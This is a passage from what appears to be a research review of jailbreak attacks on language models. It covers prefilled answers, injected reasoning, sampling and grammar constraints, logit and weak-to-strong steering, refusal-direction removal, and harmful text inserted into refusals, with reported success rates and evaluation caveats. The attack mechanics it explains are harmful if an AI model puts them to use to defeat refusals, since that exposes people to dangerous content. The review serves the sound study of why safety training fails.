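A generic opening added only a few percentage points to what the same models did without one. Each of these figures allows five tries per request, and the unforced best-group rates in the table above already average about 16%. The simplest version of the shallow-alignment account, in which any compliant opening is enough to get the model past its training, doesn't fit these newer models well, because they could often agree to help and then refuse. An opening that names the harmful subject leaves less room for a later refusal, because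 it commits the answer to particular content as well as to a tone.

Averages across models also hide how much the results varied. Some kinds of prefill worked well on one or two models and badly on the others, which is why the any-kind rate for Qwen3-Next Thinking is more than twice its best-kind rate. Training a model against the strongest kinds on the list may therefore leave it vulnerable to others. Prefills tailored to an individual model worked even better against the models that had best resisted the general list.

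### Prefilling a model that reasons

With reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues usually placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning channel. In other runs, they closed the channel before the model had written anything and prefilled the final answer. This table gives the percentage of requests on which at least one of the 115 attempts succeeded.

| Model | Unforced, with reasoning | Unforced, reasoning skipped | Reasoning prefilled | Reasoning skipped, answer prefilled |
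|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.6 | 29.6 | 25.1 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 83.2 | 14.0 | 99.4 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.9 | 8.9 | 97.8 | 96.6 |

Reasoning helped GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, refuse disallowed requests. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning, the model usually continued with a short explanation of why the request was not allowed, then refused. It complied with about 25% of requests. Skipping the reasoning removed this protection, raising the compliance rate from 0.6% to 29.6% even without a prefill, and to 100% with a prefill in the answer. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can skip the reasoning.

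Skipping the reasoning lowered the unforced rate for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B, most likely because it removed the part of the output where most of the harmful material appears. In attacks on the DeepSeek and Qwen3 families, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, nearly all of this material was in the reasoning channel, often followed by a refusal in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes. They had read some of them and found the harmful content well organised, often as numbered steps or working code.

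Models can also do this without an attack. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, includes a case in which Qwen3-8B worked through ways to evade a drug test in its reasoning and then refused in its answer. Whether that counts as a failure depends on who can read the reasoning. The user of an open-weight model can read all of it, so the counting rule fits the attackers Struppek and colleagues considered. For a hosted service that hides the reasoning, the same figures would overstate the harm that reaches the user.

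Unlike some other models, Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next Thinking mostly kept reasoning even when the attacker inserted an early end marker to skip that step, so Struppek and colleagues did not report that condition separately for them.

### Injected reasoning with and without a prefill

Brůna and colleagues tested whether harmful reasoning is enough to produce a harmful answer. They used three conditions for the opening of the answer (no prefill, one fixed phrase of agreement for every request, or a phrase that named the request), each with and without a harmful plan injected into the reasoning. An uncensored model wrote a separate plan for each request. With three models and 100 requests from AdvBench, a widely used set from 2023, this gave 1,800 test cases. All three models' interfaces accepted prefills at the time.

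DeepSeek V4 Flash's interface has an editable reasoning field, so Brůna and colleagues put the plan there. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Haiku 4.5 have no such field, so for these models they put the plan in an imitation reasoning block at the start of the visible answer. A judge model scored only the newly generated text. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced a sufficiently harmful answer.

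| Model | Injected reasoning | No prefill | Fixed prefill | Request-specific prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | No | 1 | 78 | 83 |
| | Yes | 1 | 99 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 0 | 19 | 56 |
| | Yes | 0 | 65 | 76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Injected reasoning had almost no effect on any of the models by itself, but it had a large effect when combined with a prefill. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, it raised the rate for the fixed phrase by 46 percentage points and the rate for the request-specific phrase by 20. On Gemini, the gains were 21 and 14 points, probably smaller only because the prefills alone had already reached 78% and 83%. Testing each intervention separately would therefore have underestimated their combined effect.

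DeepSeek V4 Flash resisted the answer prefills better than Gemini did. Brůna and colleagues take this as partial support for the idea that a model with exposed reasoning can use it to correct course. The comparison is weak evidence for that, since the two models also differ in training, developer and filtering. DeepSeek V4 Flash did show some sign of recovery under the fixed phrase, where it started on harmful content and then broke off in 22% of cases. Brůna and colleagues counted these as partial successes and left them out of the table.

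The success rate against Claude Haiku 4.5 was at most 1% in every condition. The model partly complied in 8% of cases when injected reasoning came with the fixed phrase, and in 5% with the request-specific one. This result stands out from the others, but each condition tried each of the 100 requests only once. One success in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and an attacker who can try 115 times per request, as in the Struppek study, would succeed on more requests than one who tries once. The requests and the request-specific phrases have also been public since 2023, so developers could have trained on them.

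It is also unclear why Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted. Brůna and colleagues tested it through Anthropic's interface, so safeguards outside the model may have contributed to the result. They note that Anthropic includes susceptibility to prefills in its evaluation criteria, citing the system card for a related model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also suggest that the model may recognise that somebody else wrote part of its answer. However, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found almost no correlation across models between detecting inserted text and resisting it.

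### Why reasoning alone did nothing

Brůna and colleagues attribute the null result to where the injected text ended. Each plan ended with a complete sentence or with the marker that closes the reasoning. Many continuations are plausible after a complete sentence, including a refusal, so safety training can still take effect. The fixed phrase of agreement broke off mid-sentence, where only a few continuations are grammatical and nearly all of them comply. In the formula above, P(H | x, ô) depends heavily on the last few tokens of ô, even when hundreds of harmful tokens come before them.

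They did not measure the next-token probabilities that this explanation concerns, but independent work supports the explanation. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) gave models harmful questions, either complete or followed by an unfinished continuation. The unfinished versions succeeded more often on every model, and when models did refuse, they tended to do so after completing the sentence. Kim and colleagues also strengthened the internal units whose activity accompanies the end of a sentence. Moderate strengthening produced more immediate refusals, which suggests a causal link, but stronger intervention made the models write unrelated text.

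Leaving a sentence unfinished doesn't always make a model less safe, however. Kim and colleagues tried nine types of continuation, and two left the models safer than the complete question did. Sentence boundaries also can't fully explain the Struppek results. The paper's examples of generic and request-specific agreement are both complete sentences, yet request-specific agreement worked more than twice as often.

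Other experiments found that unsafe reasoning does have an effect by itself. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) took the first 200 words of reasoning from a small, poorly aligned model, made other models continue from there, and judged only the final answers. The share of safe answers fell from 72.2% to 35.1% for a 32-billion-parameter model in the DeepSeek-R1 family, and from 95.2% to 76.7% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

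These results may be compatible with the null result. Peng and colleagues cut the reasoning off after a set number of words, so the model had to continue an unfinished line of thought, whereas Brůna and colleagues supplied a finished plan with a closing sentence meant to discourage further reasoning. The studies also used different models, and the DeepSeek model in the Peng study gave unsafe answers to more than a quarter of the requests even without interference. Models that permissive may be easier to steer towards unsafe answers.

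In a control in the Peng study, Qwen3-4B-Thinking had to continue reasoning taken from the 32-billion-parameter model, the safest of the DeepSeek group. Its share of safe answers still fell, to 84.4%. This drop was more than half as large as the 18.5-point drop with reasoning from a much less safe model. Having to continue another model's reasoning may therefore do some damage whatever that reasoning contains, perhaps because it replaces the safety checks the model would have written itself. The 32-billion-parameter model showed no such drop when it continued its own reasoning.

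No one has yet run the simple experiment of injecting the same harmful plan into the same model twice, once complete and once cut off mid-sentence, with no prefill in the answer. If the sentence boundary is the cause, only the cut-off plan should raise the rate of harmful answers. The explanation is plausible and has some support, but the existing results don't separate the effect of the boundary from differences between models.

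### What a prefill does to the quality of the answer

A forced opening could produce harmful answers but also lower their quality. To check, Struppek and colleagues tested prefills on harmless questions with known solutions, taken from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Qwen3-Next Instruct and Thinking kept their reasoning and lost little or nothing on MATH-500 under most kinds of prefill, and a few kinds raised their scores slightly. The exceptions were mainly prefills that broke up the text, which were also weak attacks. GPT-OSS 120B, with its reasoning skipped, lost between 10 and 54 percentage points on MATH-500, from 96.2%. On GPQA Diamond it lost 14.8 points on average, from 70.3%.

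Most of that loss in accuracy probably comes from the missing reasoning, because the starting accuracy was measured with reasoning on. But the choice of prefill mattered too, since the loss varied more than fivefold between kinds of prefill even though all of these runs skipped the reasoning. Under the three kinds that were strongest overall as attacks, GPT-OSS 120B lost 17.4, 37.7 and 33.9 points. An attacker who wants GPT-OSS 120B to solve a hard problem therefore faces a trade-off between getting past the refusal and getting a competent answer.

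Struppek and colleagues also compared prefilled models with copies whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. For each request, GPT-5.2 judged which side's best answer was clearer, more complete and deeper. It preferred the prefilled model's answer in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS 120B, but the edited copy's answer in 85.8% of cases for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The edited copies had only five attempts per request, while the prefilled models had up to 115, so the gap for the Qwen models may be wider. Keeping full marks in mathematics evidently did not guarantee a detailed harmful answer. The Qwen models may have continued past the forced opening while holding back on detail, though the comparison can't establish that.

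Researchers call the loss of ability under attack the "jailbreak tax", after *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). Nikolić, Sun and colleagues trained models to refuse harmless questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and then attacked the models. Accuracy in mathematics fell by as much as 92%. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller losses in stronger models, using 28 prompt-based attacks on a range of Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Performance fell more on tasks that needed more reasoning than on tasks that mostly needed recall. Many of the attacks made the model decode a cipher, which a prefill doesn't require, so the loss from a prefill may be a different size.

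### Requests for known facts

The ClearHarm requests are mostly for general information and need little reasoning. Struppek and colleagues name this as a limitation, and it could make the estimate of danger either too high or too low.

The success rates may overstate the danger because a harmful answer may be wrong or add little to what a determined person could already look up. Struppek and colleagues did not check the answers for accuracy, but they argue that most of the content should be correct because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, looked up each step in answers that earlier benchmarks had labelled successful and tested whether the order made sense. On three of four benchmarks, they found that 22.1% to 51.0% of the sampled successes were invalid, which casts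 doubt on that argument. Their method also passed 42.2% of a set of answers that models had made false on purpose, so it may undercount invalid answers of that kind. Nobody has run the same check on the prefill results.

The rates may also understate the danger because ClearHarm hardly tests specialised problems, such as finding out why a procedure failed. A capable model is most useful to an attacker on these problems, where a search engine gives little help. The Qwen3-Next results on harmless mathematics show that a prefilled model can still work through hard problems, and the Claude results suggest that stronger models keep more of their ability under other attacks. If prefilling overcomes a model's refusal to answer an easy factual question, it may also overcome its refusal to answer a specialised one, with worse consequences.

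Struppek and colleagues expect prefills to work on specialised requests but did not test any such requests. Researchers could do so safely with the method of Nikolić and colleagues, by training a model to refuse difficult but harmless technical questions, forcing the opening of its answers, and marking the answers against known solutions. This would measure how often the refusal fails and how good the answers are, without anyone having to produce or check dangerous material.

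## Experiments that change token choice or hidden states

An attacker who writes none of the answer can still change how the model generates it by altering the sampling settings, output format, logits or hidden states.

The success of an attack is harder to interpret when the attacker has more access to the model, because that access also makes the attack easier to carry out. Someone who can rewrite the logits can make any model write anything, so a high success rate is weak evidence about safety training unless the attacker interfered only mildly or the output stayed competent.

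### Sampling settings

Suppose a model must open with either a refusing token or a complying one, and the refusing token leads by d logits. At temperature T, the chance of compliance is

P(comply) = 1 / (1 + exp(d/T)).

If the refusal token leads the compliance token by 5 logits, the chance of compliance is 0.67% at temperature T = 1 and 7.6% at T = 2. A higher temperature narrows the gap but never reverses it, so with only these two tokens the chance of compliance stays below 50%.

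A real vocabulary also contains many tokens that make no sense as the opening of a response. If 100,000 of them are added to the example, each 20 logits behind the refusing token, their combined probability is about 0.02% at T = 1. At T = 2 it is 81%, and compliance falls to about 1.5%. A cut-off such as top-k removes these tokens and brings compliance back to 7.6%. High temperature is therefore useful as an attack mainly when combined with a rule that excludes implausible tokens. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, note that newer rules of this kind have made high temperatures practical for ordinary users too.

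The best-known study of these settings is *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang and colleagues, 2023). Zhao, Yang and colleagues repeated the attack on two Llama 2 chat models as a baseline in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2025, first released in 2024). Their results on AdvBench follow, with GPT-4 scoring how harmful the answers were.

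| Setting varied | 13B model, success (%) | 13B model, harm score | 70B model, success (%) | 70B model, harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no attack) | 1.3 | 1.05 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Temperature | 94.0 | 2.43 | 80.3 | 1.75 |
| Top-k | 95.9 | 2.64 | 61.9 | 1.13 |
| Top-p | 94.8 | 2.57 | 61.3 | 1.23 |

The two measures give very different results for the larger model. Varying top-p succeeded on 61.3% of requests by the success measure, but the harm score barely rose. The success measure comes from an earlier paper and checks for a list of refusal phrases, so it can count an answer as a success merely because it contains none of them. Many of these answers were probably neither refusals nor harmful. Zhao and colleagues also point out that Huang and colleagues had no success when the model kept its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions placed before the conversation.

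Newer models refuse more reliably, though the tests differ. Howard and colleagues took prompts that seven open-weight models refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten answers to each at a temperature of 2, with a cut-off rule. On average, 91.9% of the answers were coherent refusals, but between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. Some of those prompts were harmless, so these figures don't measure how often the models gave harmful answers.

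Raising the temperature to as high as 1 seems to make refusals less predictable but not rarer. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts on which the five runs disagreed rose from 5.1% at T = 0 to 23.6% at T = 1. Across the four models, full compliance was lowest at T = 1 (3.0%). Larsen suggests that some answers at that temperature were too incoherent to count as compliance. Llama's responses varied most on requests for copyrighted text, where it is least clear what the model should do.

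The two-token example probably exaggerates the effect of temperature because a model can refuse in many ways. Howard and colleagues found that at T = 2, 43% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to refused prompts departed from the greedy wording within four tokens, but about half of those were still refusals, just worded differently. A simple classifier given only the hidden state at the end of the request could also predict almost perfectly whether each of the seven models would refuse. Random sampling changes the wording of a refusal more than the hidden state that precedes it.

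### Output formats

Many services let a programmer require that the output follow a grammar, such as Python's. At each step, the software assigns zero probability to every token that couldn't lead to a valid program and rescales the rest. If the complying token in the earlier example were the only one that could begin a program, its probability would rise from 0.67% to 100%.

Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, tested this with off-the-shelf grammars and 502 requests for malicious code. They ran five models locally and five through commercial interfaces. One measure counted outputs that a judge model classified as harmful, and a stricter one counted code that the judge model predicted would do what was requested.

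| Models | Measure | No constraint (%) | Python grammar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Harmful output | 54.9 | 81.8 |
| Local | Does the harmful task | 36.6 | 54.6 |
| Commercial | Harmful output | 22.0 | 67.4 |
| Commercial | Does the harmful task | 11.0 | 36.6 |

The local models often complied without any attack, so the commercial models show the effect more clearly. GPT-5 resisted better than most. On one of the two benchmarks, the attack raised its rate of harmful output from 32.1% to 55.5%. GPT-5 often wrote a valid Python statement that does nothing, and when Zhang and colleagues removed that statement from the grammar, the rate rose to 70.3%.

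A much simpler format can have a similar effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) studies WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and attributes a loss of refusals to requiring a single-letter answer.

### Direct changes to the logits

Adding b to a token's logit multiplies its odds by exp(b). In the example where the complying token trails by 5 logits, adding 5 to its logit makes the two tokens equally likely, and adding 10 gives it a 99.3% chance. Unlike changing the temperature, adding to a logit can reverse the model's ranking of tokens.

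An attacker can raise the logits of words that signal agreement or lower those of words that signal refusal. Making a model begin with a word of agreement may not be enough, since Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which this succeeded only 33% of the time with Llama 2. *Strategic Deflection* (Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack called enforced decoding therefore also replaced negative words with their opposites as the answer went on.

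Suppression has an advantage over a prefill because the attacker can apply it at every step. If a model has learned to break off a harmful answer and refuse, the attacker can suppress that late refusal too. Rachidy and colleagues therefore trained models to change the subject to something harmless instead of refusing. Suppressing a list of words, however, also blocks their innocent uses, and the model may still refuse in other words.

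### Steering a large model with two small ones

Weak-to-strong steering replaces the word list with a pair of small models, one safe and one that the attacker has fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The attacker computes the difference between their log-probabilities for each possible next token and adds it to the large model's:

log p̃(y) = log p_large(y) + α[log p_unsafe(y) − log p_safe(y)] − log Z.

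Here α sets the strength of the steering, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

Suppose the refusing token leads by 5 logits in the large model and by 4 in the small safe model, while the complying token leads by 4 in the small unsafe model. With α = 1, the steering shifts the gap by 8 logits, so the complying token now leads by 3 in the large model and has a 95% chance of being chosen. Later in the answer, the two small models make nearly the same predictions, so the steering has little effect on the large model.

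Zhao and colleagues checked this on Llama-2-7B-Chat and a copy they had fine-tuned on harmful answers. They gave both models the same harmful requests and the same text so far, and the KL divergence between the models' next-token predictions fell as the answer grew longer. The models also shared more than half of their ten most likely next tokens, and this overlap increased with length. These results fit the shallow-alignment account, but the evidence is indirect because it shows where the steering term is large, not what would happen if the attacker switched it off after the opening.

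The attack succeeded on 99.4% of AdvBench requests with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 99.2% with the 70-billion-parameter version. The harm scores were 3.84 and 4.07, far above those from changing sampling settings. The small unsafe model scored 3.47 when it answered alone, so the larger models seem to have added to the harm. Two 7-billion-parameter helper models add about 20% to the computation needed to run the 70-billion-parameter model. A pair of helpers with 1.3 billion parameters each still succeeded 74.0% of the time.

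Success rates above 99% on other model families overstate the attack's effect, because Vicuna-13B already gave "successful" answers to 85.0% of the requests without an attack, and InternLM-20B to 92.1%. The success rate also depends heavily on the helper model. When Zhao and colleagues used the Llama 2 base model instead of a harmful fine-tune, the rate fell to 39.8% on the 13-billion-parameter model and 35.7% on the 70-billion-parameter one.

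*Emulated disalignment* needs no fine-tuning. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, compare a base model with its own aligned version and sample from

p(y) ∝ p_base(y)^(1+α) / p_aligned(y)^α,

which favours the tokens that safety training made less likely. They show that this approximates training the base model to do the opposite of what safety training rewards. A more thoroughly aligned model could therefore give an attacker a better guide to harmful text. For the Llama 2 pair, the average share of responses that automatic classifiers flagged as harmful was 37.0%, against 21.3% for the base model with a malicious system prompt. But the base model had no safety training to overcome. The attack makes an unprotected model worse, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, and it works only if the developer has released both versions.

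### Later tests of logit attacks

*JULI* (Wang, Hu and Wagner, 2025) reran both methods on newer models, using a score that accounts for how informative a harmful answer is. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.39 without an attack, 1.26 under weak-to-strong steering and 3.02 under emulated disalignment. Weak-to-strong steering thus did much less than the 2024 results suggest, although the helpers had only 1 billion parameters and the measure was different. Neither method works on every model. Emulated disalignment lowered the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2.14 to 0.60.

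They also tested a version of the Llama model with circuit breakers, a kind of training that disrupts the internal states behind harmful answers. Weak-to-strong steering had practically no effect on it, while emulated disalignment scored 3.36. This is probably because emulated disalignment takes most of its text from the base model, and hardening the aligned model doesn't change the base model.

The JULI attack uses a small network, trained on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, that takes the target model's log-probabilities as input and computes a correction to them. One version needs only the five most likely tokens at each step, which some commercial interfaces report. This version raised the harmfulness of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers from 1.02 to 4.19 out of 5. The interface must also let the user continue a partial answer, because the attack extends the answer by one token per call.

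JULI's corrections were small at most positions and large mainly at the beginnings of sentences, which suggests that the first few tokens are not the only ones that matter. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a model that doesn't refuse at the start may still refuse after finishing a sentence. Each new sentence may give the model another chance to refuse, and an attack that lasts the whole answer can remove those chances too.

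### Steering hidden states

The usual starting point for these attacks is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi and colleagues. They averaged a model's hidden states over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, then subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction, r. With r̂ as r scaled to length 1, they removed it from each hidden state h:

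h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂.

For example, if the hidden state h is (3, 4) and the unit refusal direction r̂ is (1, 0), removing the direction gives h′ = (0, 4). The component along r becomes zero, and the component at right angles to it is unchanged. Removing the direction throughout the network largely disabled refusal on 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

Later work suggests that refusal is more complex than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed, but steering with any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *Minionese* (2026) reviews evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate mechanisms, so a model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

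Developers can weaken refusal this way by accident. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering directions partly overlap the refusal direction and shift the success rate of attacks. *Steering Externalities* (2026) examines steering for harmless purposes and traces much of the damage to the first few tokens, where steering moves probability from refusals to compliant openings.

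In *ShallowJail*, Liu, Pei and Liu (2026) attacked models by adding a vector to their hidden states during generation. The vector was the average hidden state for a few compliant openings minus the average for a few refusing ones, and the steering was stronger at first than later. On AdvBench, it raised the attack success rate from 0.1% to 90.2% for Qwen3-4B, from 0.5% to 86.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 6.4% to 97.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a broader set of forbidden questions, the success rates with steering ranged from 48.7% to 58.3%.

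The experiments by Liu and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that early tokens are what matter. Across three sets of requests, steering only the early phase averaged 59.0% for Qwen3-4B and 81.7% for Llama, compared with 75.6% and 83.0% for steering throughout. Early steering therefore produced most of the effect, but the early phase lasted more than a hundred tokens, far longer than the opening of a refusal.

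Unless their code differed from their formula, Liu and colleagues' comparison with late steering never tested late steering. The formula defines the late strength as a multiple of the early strength, so setting the early strength to zero switches off both. They take the low averages, 1.0% and 4.3%, as evidence that late steering is ineffective, but these results are almost the same as for the unsteered models.

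### Access, cost and quality

The table sets out what each intervention takes and what is known about its output.

| Intervention | Access | Main cost | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling settings | Any interface that offers them | About ten tries per request | Low harm scores in the Llama 2 tests; high temperatures can make text incoherent |
| Format constraint | Any interface that accepts a grammar | One ordinary request | Valid code, over half of the harmful outputs doing the requested task |
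| Weak-to-strong steering | Full next-token probabilities | Two small models with the same vocabulary | More harmful than the small unsafe model's own answers |
| JULI | Top-five log-probabilities and continuation of partial answers | A small trained network and one call per token | Informative answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Hidden-state steering | The weights | A steering direction, computed once | Less fluent, and repetitive if the steering is too strong |

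### Missing safeguard or damaged model

Format constraints provide the best evidence of a missing safeguard. If the grammar had damaged the models' ability to program, less of their harmful output should have worked. The share that worked, which is the stricter rate divided by the looser one, was about 50% for the commercial models without the grammar and 54% with it. For the local models, it was about 67% either way. These figures show no sign that the constraint made the models less capable. However, they rely on a judge model's estimates of whether the code would work, which matched a person's verdicts 85% of the time.

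Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write unrelated, harmless programs when a grammar prevented it from refusing. Its rate of harmful output under the grammar fell from 83.1% to 5.6%. Similar training with ordinary refusals as the preferred answers left the rate at 77.4%. The model had evidently lacked a safe way to respond in code, and training could supply one. The loss in ordinary programming performance varied by model. LLaMA3-8B's success rate on harmless programming problems fell from 53.7% to 46.9%.

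In a control experiment in *JULI*, Wang and colleagues ran their logit attack's correcting network without the target model's own predictions. The network wrote mostly gibberish and scored 0.78 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against 3.44 for the full attack. The harmful content must therefore have come largely from the target, so the attack left much of the target's knowledge usable.

Results for hidden-state steering are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a model. On AdvBench it rose from 1.5 to 15.7 for Llama and from 1.3 to 4.4 for Qwen3-4B. Some of the rise would be expected even if the text stayed fluent, because each model scored its own output and an aligned model assigns low probability to harmful answers. But the tenfold rise for Llama could also mean that the text had deteriorated, and Liu and colleagues did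 not test whether the steered models could still solve problems correctly. Zhu and colleagues found that strong models keep most of their ability under attack, but they studied prompts that don't interfere with the model's internal calculations, so their finding doesn't show whether steered models keep theirs.

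## Experiments that redirect an answer partway through

A model that has started a harmful answer may still stop and refuse. To measure how often this happens, researchers write harmful text into an answer and let the model continue it. In a deep-prefill test, the answer is harmful from its first word, while in a random-insertion test it starts as a refusal and turns harmful later.

### Taking over after a long harmful opening

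A deep-prefill test needs long harmful answers, which well-aligned models rarely write. For *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and collected its answers to four benchmarks. The answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. To test a model at depth d, they placed the first d tokens of an answer in the model's turn, let it write 50 more tokens and searched them for refusal phrases such as "I cannot".

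On AdvBench, the open models shown refused nearly every request without a prefill, but fewer than 10% after a prefill of 25 harmful tokens. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens. Across all four benchmarks, it fell to between 0 and 15% as the prefill grew towards 2,500 tokens. With a 500-token prefill, Gemma-2-9b-it refused 1.3% of requests on one benchmark and 0.4% or none on the others.

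The drop after 25 tokens probably has more to do with openings than with recovery. One harmful answer printed in the paper uses about its first 20 tokens to agree and announce a detailed guide. If the others are similar, a 25-token prefill is much the same as the request-specific agreement that Struppek and colleagues tested.

At the other extreme, an attacker who can supply 2,500 tokens of a 3,500-token answer already has most of it. The practical danger depends on how much the model adds. In examples from Claude Sonnet 4, Zhang and colleagues found that prefills of 100 to 200 tokens with only generic or placeholder content were enough, and the model sometimes continued for more than 4,000 tokens. An attacker evidently doesn't need much expertise to write such a prefill.

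The 50-token window may also make models look worse than they are. A model with a 1% chance of starting a refusal at each token will refuse within 50 tokens about 40% of the time and within 500 tokens about 99% of the time. The test would give this model a refusal rate of about 40%, although it nearly always stops eventually, after writing a good deal of harmful text. The test also searches only for refusal phrases, so the curves show how often models fail to refuse, which isn't quite the same as how often they add harm.

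### Interrupting a refusal

To build the random insertions that test their theory of autoregressive consistency, Lyu and colleagues started from a harmful request x, a refusal r and a harmful answer h. They cut the refusal off after a random number of tokens, i, added the first q tokens of the harmful answer, and let the model continue from

x, r₁, …, rᵢ, h₁, …, h_q.

With i = 0, this is an ordinary prefill.

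On HEx-PHI, inserting a harmful span partway through an answer succeeded more than 75% of the time against both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it. Longer spans generally worked better, but ten tokens could be enough to redirect a refusal.

The refusal before the harmful span gave almost no protection. Lyu and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary refusals, then compared the two attacks. With 25 harmful tokens, the prefill succeeded 75.3% of the time and the insertion 76.6%. With 100 tokens, the rates were 84.3% and 85.8%.

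### The harmful-continuation margin

A model may be easier to redirect at some points in a refusal than at others. Lyu and colleagues score each partial answer τ by how strongly the model favours more harm over a new refusal:

Φ(τ) = log p(h | τ) − log p(r | τ).

Here h is the next stretch of the harmful answer and r is a short refusal. A higher margin means that the harmful text is more probable relative to the refusal. In practice, the margin uses the average log-probability per token, because longer texts have lower total probabilities, and r is the most probable of four stock refusals.

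Suppose the harmful continuation has an average log-probability of −0.5 per token and the best refusal has an average of −2. The margin is 1.5, so a typical token of the harmful text is about 4.5 times as probable as a typical token of the refusal. The harmful text can still be less probable as a whole. If it has 20 tokens and the refusal has four, their total log-probabilities are −10 and −8, so the model is about seven times as likely to write that exact refusal as that exact continuation.

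The model could also comply or refuse in many other words, so the sign of the margin doesn't reliably predict what it will do. Lyu and colleagues use the margin to rank insertion points when choosing training examples. They measure success rates with a separate keyword check on the next 50 tokens, which has the same weaknesses as the check in the deep-prefill test.

### Whether depth is the whole problem

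Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse after harmful 50-token prefills. Afterwards, a 50-token prefill succeeded 9.0% of the time, but a 50-token insertion after a refusal succeeded 22.3% of the time. This suggests that models are vulnerable not only because safety training doesn't extend far enough into the answer, since training on longer harmful openings would then have solved the problem.

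Depth still seems to be a large part of the problem. The same insertion had succeeded 80.4% of the time against the model trained on ordinary refusals, so training with prefills removed most of the weakness. The gap between the two attacks after this training was also much smaller for Gemma-2-9b-it, where the prefill succeeded 13.5% of the time and the insertion 17.0%.

Random insertion is also compatible with the original diagnosis of shallow alignment, because harmful text placed late in an answer should work if safety training leaves the model's late predictions close to the base model's. The experiments more strongly challenge the idea that a safe opening protects everything after it. Qi and colleagues made base models much safer by forcing them to open with a refusal, but they did not interrupt those refusals.

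It is unclear how far the results apply to current models, because Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it date from 2023 and 2024 and have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Insertion requires control of the answer's text, and an attacker with that control could delete the refusal and use a prefill instead. Insertion therefore gives attackers little new power. It is more useful to defenders, who can use it to check whether a safeguard covers more than the opening of an answer.

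### Drift within long reasoning

Long reasoning leaves more room for an answer to go wrong. Someone can insert material into the reasoning, or the prompt can lead the model to reason its own way to an unsafe answer, and the two cases need different evidence.

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserts an unhelpful thought at the start of a model's reasoning, then lets the model continue reasoning so that it has a chance to correct itself. The difference in performance with and without the inserted thought measures how well the model recovers.

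More reasoning doesn't always help, because a model can use it to justify a planted idea. In a harmless example from *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model had to write a haiku about a quark after the experimenters had planted the concept of antibiotics. Despite a warning about the true topic, the model wrongly reasoned that the user had corrected the request, and it wrote about antibiotics.

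An attacker can also plant text without direct access to the model's answer. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents in a simulated computer network, using untrusted text that imitated the target model's own reasoning. The attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time, but success depended heavily on the model. Removing the tags that mark text as reasoning did not reliably stop them. This report classes them as prompt attacks because the text arrives through the model's input, but they exploit the same tendency to continue an established line of thought.

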